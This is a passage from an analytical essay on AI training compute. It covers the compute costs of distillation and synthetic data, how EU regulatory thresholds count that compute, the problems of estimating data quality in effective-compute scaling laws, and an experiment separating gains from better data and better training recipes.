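A developer can have a model write new training material instead of paying people for it. This material is data in the ordinary sense, because another model trains on it, but generating it takes compute that the usual count leaves out.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the model being trained is called the student, and the model whose outputs it learns from is the teacher. In one version, both models read the same text, and at each token the teacher gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text reads "the cat slept on the sofa". Ordinary training tells the student only that "sofa" was right. A teacher might give "sofa" 40%, "bed" 30% and "floor" 10%, and the student learns to match all of these. The two kinds of training minimize different errors:

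ordinary training: −log s(actual next token)

distillation: −[t(1) × log s(1) + t(2) × log s(2) + …]

Here s is the student's probability for a token, t is the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The student gets more information from each token, so it can usually learn the same thing from less text.

In the other version, the teacher generates whole passages, questions or answers, and the student trains on them like any other text. *AI Insights*, a UK government guide, explains that when the teacher's output also includes its reasoning, the student can learn both the final answer and how to reach it. This version needs only the teacher's output, so a developer can use another company's model as the teacher.

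The student looks efficient because the standard formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, counts only the student's parameters (N) and training tokens (D). As Epoch AI explains, running a model over a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4 more. A teacher generating text skips the backward pass. If it has ten times as many parameters as the student, and the student trains once on every token, generating the text takes about 20 operations for every 6 used in training, and the formula leaves out those 20.

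### DistilBERT with the teacher included

An early example is DistilBERT, a 2019 language model distilled from the larger BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain in compute efficiency is therefore about 33× (100/3).

Nobody could have made DistilBERT without first training BERT, though. With the teacher included, the total is 103 units and the gain is 100/103, slightly less than 1. But one teacher can have many students, and each could bear an equal share of its cost:

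| Students sharing BERT's compute | Compute charged to each | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher not counted | 3 | 33× |
| 1 | 103 | 0.97× |
| 10 | 13 | 7.7× |
| 100 | 4 | 25× |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 32× |

A developer who already has BERT needs only the 3 units of compute for distillation, while one starting from nothing needs 103. Dividing BERT's training compute among its student models is fairer when there are many of them, but it makes DistilBERT's efficiency depend on how many other people later distill BERT, which has nothing to do with how DistilBERT was trained.

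Even the 33× is probably too high. A compute-equivalent gain compares models at equal performance, and BERT would have needed less than its full training compute to reach 97% of its final capability. If it needed half, the gain would be about 17×. The teacher also has to process the student's training text, which would add about 56% to the student's own compute at DistilBERT's size relative to BERT. If the 3% leaves this out, the real figure is about 4.7%, and the gain falls to 21× before any correction for performance.

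### A disputed case from 2025

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) make the same complaint about DeepSeek-V3, the model whose low cost Amodei called normal. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the cost of R1, a stronger reasoning model whose outputs helped to train V3, and conclude that the true cost was much greater.

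That conclusion may be too strong, because the V3 figure may already include most of the teacher's compute. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 by further training V3's pretrained base. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute. If the other 80% was V3's pretraining, the V3 figure leaves out compute equal to about a quarter of that pretraining, or at most $1.5 million. This rough calculation ignores the compute used to generate the training examples, and V3 may have learned from an earlier version of R1.

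Outsiders can rarely measure how much compute goes into generating synthetic data, because companies don't publish that spending separately. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, most of it on something other than the final training runs of released models. Some of that majority may have gone to generating data.

### Catching up and moving ahead

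Distillation helps developers who are behind much more than those in front, because of the ceiling Ho points out. Suppose the best existing teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A developer with 3 × 10²³ FLOP might nearly match it, which looks like a gain of about 33× in effective compute. For a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP, the same gain would mean an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but there is no model of that quality to learn from. The gain shrinks towards 1 as the student's budget approaches the teacher's.

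Ho therefore thinks distillation is probably less relevant to the most advanced models. He isn't sure this always holds, and sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from its own GPT-4.5. A distilled model could outperform its teacher if its developer adds other improvements, but distillation wouldn't explain the extra progress.

This creates a problem for efficiency trends measured on small models. Suppose a developer distills a 10²⁵ FLOP teacher into a student that uses 10²³ FLOP and performs like a model trained directly with 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 10. A year later, the developer trains a new teacher with the same methods and four times the compute. A new student, again using 10²³ FLOP, performs like a model trained directly with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 40.

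Someone tracking the student models would report a fourfold efficiency improvement in a year, although the methods hadn't changed. Multiplying this by the fourfold growth in the largest training runs would give a 16-fold rise in effective compute, but the best model's effective compute rose only fourfold. The assumed growth is realistic, since Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024.

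Byrnes and a commenter on his essay disagreed about whether such gains continue. The commenter thought distillation gave small models a single jump, after which they improved at the same pace as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher will still produce a better student, even if the student stays at, say, 50 billion parameters. The commenter agreed, and accepted that the improvement would come largely from data. But if the teacher improved because it used more compute, as it may have, then attributing the student's gain to data hides where it came from.

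A small model can also improve a lot on one test without becoming much more capable overall. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after further training on synthetic data. The further training used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Small models trained this way still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, so a rate of progress based on GSM8K alone would be a poor guide to general progress, even if it included the teacher's compute.

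Some of the studies described earlier try to leave out distilled models for these reasons, but they can only leave out the ones they know about.

### Self-play and the argument from algorithms

The same commenter used AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, to argue that synthetic data belongs with algorithms. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure improves on those suggestions by exploring how the game might continue. The network then trains to match the search's choice. Each time the network improves, the search starts from better suggestions and produces better training data.

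Self-play doesn't have distillation's ceiling, because the teacher is the network plus search, which is stronger than the network alone. Self-play also has no separate teacher whose training could be left out of the count.

AlphaGo Zero used far more compute to generate its data through search than to train on it. Erben and colleagues estimate that search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and training about 10¹¹. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute and make AlphaGo Zero look hundreds of times more efficient than it was.

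The argument is weaker for synthetic text, because a language model that writes textbook passages learned to do so from human writing, and training it took a lot of compute. A developer who gets better passages from the same teacher with the same compute, perhaps through better instructions, has improved the method. If the passages are better only because the teacher is bigger, the gain comes from compute. Developers often improve the method and use a bigger teacher at the same time, and an outsider can't tell from the finished corpus how much each contributed.

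Byrnes replied that he had reworded his essay to clarify the scope of his learning-method category. The rewording is enough for his purpose. It doesn't answer the commenter's argument about where self-play belongs, because a rule that puts all synthetic data in another category would separate AlphaGo Zero's games from the search that produced them.

### How official rules count the compute

Regulators have to decide whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts as training compute, because some laws use training compute to determine which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. An explanatory passage in the Act counts synthetic data generation toward the training total.

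The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which compute to count for synthetic data and distillation. If the synthetic data is not publicly accessible, developers should include the compute used to generate it, even for examples they discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Developers need not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. They can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation.

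The rule on discarded samples can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best 1 trillion to train a student with 50 billion parameters. By the standard formula, training the student takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. As the guidelines are worded, making the generated data public would reduce the total to 3 × 10²³. The teacher's own training would not count either way, even if it took 10²⁶ FLOP.

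The Commission's guidelines also exclude compute for experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. A failed test of a new data recipe therefore doesn't count, even if it leads to a better recipe. The guidelines do count compute used to produce a particular model, including compute used to generate private synthetic data.

A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. For models below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating parameters, which seems to leave out data generation. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

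Erben and colleagues proposed a different test, which would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play counts because AlphaGo Zero's games would be much less useful for training a different model. Computing the probabilities that a teacher supplies during the student's training also counts. The test excludes the computation used to generate a synthetic dataset that other developers could reuse, even if the dataset is private.

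This distinction also helps classify efficiency gains. Data useful only to the model that helped make it is hard to separate from the training procedure. A reusable dataset is more like the corpora in the earlier sections, which a developer can make once and use for many models.

Casper and colleagues would count much more, including what goes into training a teacher and creating datasets. They exempt resources a developer gets free from others, but suggest regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the previous six months. That would stop a developer from lowering its total by publishing its own synthetic data.

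| Compute used for | Standard formula | Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Left out | Counted, with discarded samples | Counted only if it depends on the student's current state | Counted |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Left out | Left out if reusable | Left out if others made it; possibly counted if the developer recently released it |
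| Training the teacher | Left out | Left out | Left out, by the two criteria | Counted, unless the teacher is a free resource from others |

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and money, because developers can substitute one kind of data for another. Text written by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while text written by people is expensive and takes none. A developer close to a compute limit could hire more writers, and one close to a spending limit could generate more text.

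## Why a data term is hard to add to effective-compute models

Most formulas for effective compute start from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Adding a term for data quality to this equation is easy, but records of past training runs contain almost no information for measuring data quality.

### The formula behind effective compute

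The usual scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and others, who fitted it to more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

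Gundlach and colleagues reproduce the fitted values: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, these values give a loss of 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13, or a perplexity of about 8.4.

In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues add progress to this law by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time:

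N_eff = N × exp(a × t)

D_eff = D × exp(b × t)

t is the number of years since a reference year, and a and b are growth rates. Ho and colleagues replace N and D in the law with N_eff and D_eff, so a later model has a lower loss than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Because training compute C is about 6ND, effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which equals C × exp((a + b) × t). Effective compute doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years even if C stays the same.

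Their fitted constants imply that a is about 0.06 and b about 0.9. Each year, effective model size therefore grows by about 6% and effective data by a factor of about 2.5. Together these double effective compute every 8.7 months, close to the 8.4-month median that Ho and colleagues report.

Only the sum of a and b is reliable, though. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the law to resampled versions of their dataset, a high value of one rate tended to come with a low value of the other, while combined progress was positive in about 95% of the fits. Their 231 models were too few to separate the two kinds of progress already in the formula, let alone a third.

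### Better text or better learning

The rate b covers everything that makes a token of training text more useful. To separate better text from better learning, effective data can be written as D × q × e. Here q is data quality relative to a reference corpus, and e is data-use efficiency relative to a reference training recipe. The law becomes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D × q × e)^β

Only the product of q and e affects the loss. Developers could quadruple that product by keeping their recipe and improving the corpus until each token is worth four of the old ones, or by keeping the corpus and finding a recipe that learns four times as much from each token. Either way, the model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has 800 billion effective tokens, and its loss falls from 2.13 to 2.04.

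An analyst who knew the exact size, token count and loss of every model ever trained could work out that q × e had risen 4-fold, but not whether the text (q) or the recipe (e) had improved. Both could have doubled, or the text could have improved 8-fold while the recipe became half as efficient. Collecting more models of the same kind doesn't help, because their losses also depend on q and e only through the product.

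Statisticians call this an identification problem. The two worlds differ only in how well the old recipe would do on the new corpus, and developers have little reason to train that combination. The old recipe would get the full gain from the new corpus in the first world and none in the second. Without such runs, an analyst needs evidence about q from outside the formula, much as Jorgenson and Griliches used wages to measure the quality of labor.

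### Comparing models trained on different text

Researchers could compare corpora by training the same model on each and recording its loss, but the loss depends on which text they use to measure it. If they test each model on unseen text from its own corpus, a corpus of repetitive product listings may produce a very low loss because they are easy to predict.

The irreducible loss E also depends on the text. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at 1.9 for C4, the corpus they trained on, and cite estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for other collections and fits. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.1 on text with an E of 1.7, and another has a loss of 2.2 on text with an E of 2.0. The first has the lower loss, but the second is closer to the best possible loss on its text, 0.2 above it compared with 0.4 for the first.

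Testing every model on the same text avoids this problem, but it favors models trained on text that resembles the test. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, while keeping the total amount of training text the same, cut the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. By their estimate, a typical year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change had the same effect as nearly four years of progress. They expect the effect to distort results for only a few models in their dataset, mainly large ones, such as GPT-2, that were trained before including Wikipedia became common. Still, perplexity can depend strongly on the choice of training text, which Byrnes tends to understate in his argument about the 3× a year.

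The value of q also depends on the benchmark. Relative to FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline has a q of more than 2 on the DCLM competition's three summary measures, but only about 1 on one version of MMLU.

Efficiency estimates also depend on the performance level chosen. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. Over a year, the first rate gives a 3-fold saving and the second roughly 250,000-fold. A multiplier for data quality would be just as sensitive to the chosen level if researchers measured it this way.

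Fitting a formula to all the models avoids choosing a single level, but it requires a lot of good data, as Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. It also assumes a particular form for the scaling law, and that form is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Data, compute and time rise together

A researcher could try to estimate q statistically from its effect on many models. But developers have used more compute, more text, better text and better recipes at the same time, so a regression can't reliably separate their effects on the loss.

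Some apparent algorithmic progress may be growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, developers who only train larger transformers each year will appear to be improving their algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that one series of models gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to an ordinary transformer.

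Differences between companies, which Ho and colleagues' formula ignores, cause another problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how they bias the estimates. He adds a term ε for how much better or worse a company is than the trend. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that the model is so large that its size no longer matters and that the irreducible loss is zero. Taking logarithms then gives:

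ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

The rate of progress is β_year/β, where β_year is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss at a fixed amount of data. An analyst can observe the loss L, the amount of data D and the date, but not ε, a company's departure from the trend. If companies with more data also tend to be better than the trend, the regression attributes some of their advantage to data.

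For example, suppose the true β is 0.37 and two companies release models in the same year. The second company has ten times as much data and also gets twice as much from each token. Its effective data is 20 times larger, so its loss is 33% of the first company's. An analyst who attributes the whole difference in loss to the tenfold difference in data will estimate β at 0.48, which is too high and makes progress look slower than it was.

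Whitfill proves that, under mild assumptions, the estimated rate of progress is too low if better companies use more data (a positive correlation between ln D and ε) and too high if they use less. He can't determine which applies. Companies with large datasets may also have better engineers, but a company with better algorithms may be able to beat its rivals without collecting as much text.

Filtering is another reason to expect a negative correlation between the amount of data and its quality, because it leaves a developer with fewer but more useful tokens. In the regression, the loss would barely rise as D fell, so the amount of data would seem to matter little.

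Whitfill finds a hint of this pattern in the estimates of β, which are around 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' analysis of published models. The possible ninefold overstatement assumes that the whole difference is bias. Using the original scaling law's β of 0.28 instead of 0.37 would make it sevenfold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many ways. Ho and colleagues explain the gap differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and in much of that range scaling laws with very different constants have similar slopes.

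Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between ln D and ε, the regression estimated 16.5%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it estimated 93%. He cautions that the exact figures depend on his assumption about how much companies differ.

Measuring each company's data quality would remove part of ε, but developers of leading models rarely publish their training data. Even its quantity is uncertain. For about 90 models, Ho and colleagues didn't know how many times the developers had trained on the same text. When the researchers measured D by the tokens a model saw in training and dropped those models, the median doubling time was 3.5 months. When they kept those models and assumed one pass for each, it was 9.1 months.

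Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changed companies' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might be such an event. Estimating a data term would also require that the event not change the quality of the training text, which is less likely if companies with fewer chips respond by filtering their text more strictly.

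### A filter's value depends on compute

So far q has been a single number for each corpus. But a strict filter loses value once a developer needs more text than it keeps. A common rule, which Hoffmann and others recommended, is to train on 20 tokens for each parameter. N is then D/20, and the formula C = 6ND becomes:

C = 0.3 × D²

A developer following this rule uses up a filtered corpus of 1 trillion tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and an unfiltered corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 100 times as much compute.

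Suppose the filter keeps the best 1 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, and each one is worth four average tokens. If the developer trains on each token only once, effective data, measured in average tokens, changes as follows:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Effective data, filtered | Effective data, unfiltered | Advantage of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²¹ | 0.1 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 0.1 trillion | 4× |
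| 3 × 10²³ | 1 trillion | 4 trillion | 1 trillion | 4× |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 trillion | 4 trillion | 2 trillion | 2× |
| 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 trillion | 4 trillion | 4 trillion | None |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 trillion | 4 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.4× |

A study at 10²² FLOP would find that the filter makes data four times as effective. At 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however, the filter reduces the total amount of effective data the developer has. Multiplying compute by four at that scale would be badly wrong, so the multiplier has to be a function of compute.

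Developers can delay the problem by training on the filtered text repeatedly, although the model eventually learns less from each further pass. The example assumes that repeated passes have no value, so it understates how long the filter keeps its advantage.

Developers now often train on many more than 20 tokens per parameter so that the model is smaller and cheaper to run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses 600 tokens per parameter, following DeepSeek V4. Training compute in FLOP is then C = 0.01 × D², where D is the number of training tokens, so a 1-trillion-token corpus runs out at 10²² FLOP.

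Mohri and colleagues tested how the value of filtering changes with compute. They took 670 million tokens of raw text from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the loosest keeping about half the tokens and the strictest 2.1%. They trained models of many sizes on all six datasets and measured the average loss on three other collections of text. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, while models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the raw text after enough training.

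In these results, the ranking of the same corpora reversed between small and large models. This is hard to fit into the formula with q, where each corpus has the same quality at every model size.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on up to 10 billion tokens, using only one filter, which keeps 13% of the text. From these runs, they project that training on the full 240 trillion tokens of raw text would beat training on the filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, and still expect filtering to matter for developers with limited compute. The projection covers 24,000 times more text than they tested. Under the 20-token rule, the filtered text would run out at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if the projection is right, the filter's advantage would shrink gradually over the next 3,000-fold increase in compute.

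Two other studies found that the best filter depends on how much training a developer plans to do. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) divided web data into pools by quality and asked, for example, whether a developer should train on the best pool six times or on the three best pools twice each. They estimated how useful each pool is at first and how quickly it loses value with repetition, then used these estimates to predict the results of training on combinations of pools. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* points out that this study's evidence comes from models that combine images and text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a broader selection from the top 10% of documents overtook a smaller one as training continued and the smaller one stopped yielding gains.

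Unlike a strict data filter, which helps most when compute is scarce, some improvements in method help more as compute grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example. If T is training compute and S is the level of software, capability equals min(S, T) × T. Once S reaches T, better software adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. If a developer adopts both a strict filter and an improvement of this kind, the combined multiplier could rise, fall or stay level as compute grows.

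Published benchmark results are too sparse to show which of these happens. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks but didn't have enough starting models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute to check how efficiency gains change with scale.

### A quality index

The most direct repair is to choose a reference corpus, give it a quality of 1 and score other corpora against it. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add such a score, Q, to the Chinchilla law:

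L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

The constant γ determines how strongly data quality, Q, affects the loss. To measure it, the researchers took text from C4, gave the original version a Q of 1, and damaged some samples by replacing half of their tokens with random ones. If they damaged 25% of the samples, Q was 0.75. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of damage between 0% and 50%, and repeated every combination three times. They also ran similar experiments on translation.

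Subramanyam and colleagues damaged a known amount of text and kept the recipe fixed, so they could measure the effect of quality separately from data-use efficiency. In the language experiments, β and γ were both about 0.4. Rearranging their formula gives effective data of D × Q^(γ/β), and with these values the exponent is about 1. A corpus with a Q of 0.5 is therefore worth about as much as a clean corpus half its size. They conclude from γ being below 1 that effective data falls less than proportionally as quality falls, but their formula doesn't support this for language modeling.

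Scoring a real corpus is harder. DCLM-Baseline, for example, doesn't differ from C4 by a known percentage of random tokens. It also produces better models than C4, so its Q would have to be above 1, but Subramanyam and colleagues define 1 as the maximum. All the language models in their experiments were the same size and were trained on their text only once, so the results can't show how Q changes with model size or when good text runs out.

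Researchers could instead score a corpus by training a standard model on it. The DCLM results suggest that the ranking of corpora would be fairly stable but that the size of the gains would vary, so an index of these scores would have to specify the training recipe, the benchmark and the amount of compute. It could cover only corpora that researchers can train on, which excludes those of the leading companies.

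### A term based on spending

Another option is to measure data by what developers spend on it. Effective data could be D × e × (S/S₀)^η, where S is spending on data, S₀ is spending in a reference year and η is a constant that sets how much quality rises with spending. If η were 0.5, quadrupling spending would double quality, q. This has the advantage of treating data as something developers buy, and a forecaster could extrapolate the spending trend.

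Someone would still have to estimate η. Estimating it from improvements in models brings back the original problem of separating the contributions of data, compute and training recipes, because all three have improved or grown together. If η is too high, the formula credits data with gains that came from the recipe, and the mistake can't be detected from the loss. Data spending, S, is also hard for outsiders to observe, and it is close to zero for a developer who downloads a free dataset such as FineWeb-Edu.

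Spending is probably more useful for expert-written tasks, because they have prices. Even then, estimating η would require experiments in which a developer trained the same model on different amounts of purchased material.

### Several measures in place of one

Gundlach and colleagues suggest replacing the single compute multiplier with several measures of algorithmic progress, including efficiency, stability, capability and deployment cost. Some of the changes they tested saved little compute but made training more reliable, and other well-known methods shorten a training run without changing its FLOP count. A single multiplier captures little or none of these benefits.

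Their list has no axis for data, but one could be added. Researchers could publish DCLM-Baseline's gain over C4 at several amounts of compute and on several benchmarks, all with the same recipe, instead of assigning the corpus a single value of q. Readers could then see whether a corpus was good for general knowledge but poor for code, or whether its advantage disappeared in larger runs. The same table could list gains from new recipes on a fixed corpus, and a third set of runs could measure how much the two kinds of gain overlap.

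A table of data multipliers for each benchmark and amount of compute would describe the evidence more accurately than a single multiplier, but effective-compute models need a single number. To use the table, a forecaster would have to choose a benchmark and an amount of compute, and for future systems that amount is larger than anyone has tested.

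## Experiments that change the data and the training recipe separately

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a small version of the test that Beren Millidge proposed, training models with old and new recipes on old and new corpora. They published it on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. They found that data had contributed more than recipes, but their figures show that the two gains overlap a good deal, so data's share depends on how one divides the overlap.

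### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han chose one published training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's and ending with that of OLMo-2, a model from the research institute Ai2. The recipes differ in architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values, learning-rate schedule and other settings. Patel and Han also chose seven public corpora for the same years. The first is OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and the last is Ultra-FineWeb.

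They trained models with different recipes and corpora at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several ways of splitting the compute between model size and amount of text, and kept the split that gave the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus.

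To turn scores into compute multipliers, they measured how little compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the score that a reference one reached with a given amount. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0×, or 1.51× a year, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×, or 1.24× a year.

Patel and Han divide the 12.0-fold efficiency gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from recipes and report that data gave 3.24 times more efficiency. Because efficiency gains compound, it's fairer to compare doublings. Data gave about 3.6 doublings and recipes about 1.9, so on this measure data contributed a little less than twice as much.

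### Scale, tuning and the choice of test

The largest runs in the experiment used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 million times less than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pretraining runs. Patel and Han think this small scale hides most of what recipe research achieved, which they believe was mainly to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models and training runs grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Researchers spent much of the period removing these limits, for example by moving the normalization steps inside the network and choosing better initial values. The GPT-2 recipe rarely has such problems at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the experiment shows little benefit from the fixes.

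The 3.7× multiplier is probably too low for today's largest models. At 10²⁵ FLOP the GPT-2 recipe might not train successfully, and the multiplier would then have no finite value, because no amount of compute would bring the old recipe level with the new one. Gundlach and colleagues' definition of the gain allows for this case. There is also some historical evidence that small experiments miss the biggest advances. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago XLab team reviewed the literature, ran some small tests, and concluded that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

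The 12.0× gain from data could shrink or grow at larger scale. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. On the other hand, OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. A developer training on 20 tokens per parameter would use it up at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just over twice the largest budget in the experiment. Beyond that point, the 2019 corpus would fall behind for lack of text, whatever its quality, so the measured gain from newer corpora could grow.

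Tuning adds uncertainty, mostly to the recipe gains. Patel and Han treated the peak learning rate, which limits how far each training step can move the parameters, as the most important setting. They tuned it at five points for each recipe and fitted a formula for the rest, except for OLMo-2, where they used Ai2's published rates. They warn that the true uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger than their error bars. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who tune one small setup very hard, have improved their methods by an estimated 1.6× a year on fixed data. Six years at that rate would give about 17×, more than the 12.0× for data, but nobody has shown that the rate held that long.

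Results also depend on the test. The Pile, an older corpus, did much worse on OLMES than OpenWebText, although it is far larger. OLMES consists largely of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English prose, while the Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. A developer who wanted a model to read patents might well have ranked the Pile higher. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it has more text.

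They had to extrapolate to get the multipliers for the Pile and for the GPT-NeoX recipe. GPT-NeoX beat the GPT-2 recipe at the four smaller budgets but did worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-NeoX had the lower loss on text from FineWeb-Edu, however. They suspect that noise in the OLMES scores caused the reversal, so noise may affect other cells too.

Their choice of corpora also limits what the data figure covers. Most are selections from Common Crawl, so the 12.0× mainly measures better filtering and extraction of web text. They didn't test expert-written examples, synthetic data or reinforcement-learning environments. They also gave every model GPT-2's tokenizer, which excludes any gain from splitting text into tokens more efficiently.

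### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are "mostly independent". They fitted a simple formula to the grid of 49 scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

This formula explains 88% of the variation in scores. The remaining 12% includes noise and any interaction between recipe and corpus. This suggests that a developer can benefit from a better recipe or a better corpus without needing a particular version of the other.

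If the gains were independent in compute as well, they would multiply to about 44× (12.0 × 3.7). But Patel and Han measured the joint gain directly, from the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus to the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus, and found 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Their published ranges, of one standard deviation each way, don't explain the difference, because the product is about 26× even with both separate gains at the bottom of their ranges, while the joint gain is about 20× at the top of its range.

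Because the two gains overlap so much, data's share depends on which one is credited first. The table gives data's share for each order, measured on a logarithmic scale. The shares are calculated from Patel and Han's figures, though they don't divide the gains this way themselves.

| Order of credit | Factor for data | Factor for recipes | Data's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
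| Data last | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average of both orders (Shapley) | 7.0× | 2.1× | 72% |

The table assumes that Patel and Han used the 2019 recipe when they measured the gain from data, and the 2019 corpus when they measured the gain from recipes. They don't state which versions they used. If they used the 2025 versions, the labels "first" and "last" swap and the average stays at 72%. If they used something in between, none of the rows is exact. Data gets at least half of the credit under either the 2019 or the 2025 assumption, but a range from 52% to 92% is too wide to support a single figure for its share.

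The 88% is consistent with this overlap. Suppose a model's score rises by the same amount for every doubling of effective compute. Compared with the old recipe on the old corpus, the new corpus alone then adds 3.6 doublings, the new recipe alone adds 1.9, and the two together add 3.9. Fitting the same kind of additive formula to these four results explains about 94% of their variation, even though the joint gain in effective compute is a third of what multiplying the separate gains predicts. The percentage stays high because most of the variation comes from the large difference between good and bad corpora, which the formula captures, and little comes from the shortfall when both corpus and recipe are new.

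The 88% also comes from a grid with one training run per cell, whereas the curves behind the multipliers use at least three runs per point. The grid is for 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the 12.0× and 3.7× are for 10¹⁹. These differences make the comparison between the 88% and the joint gain inexact. At least one interaction between data and recipe appeared during training, when the experimenters' version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile.

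### Data selection with different optimizers

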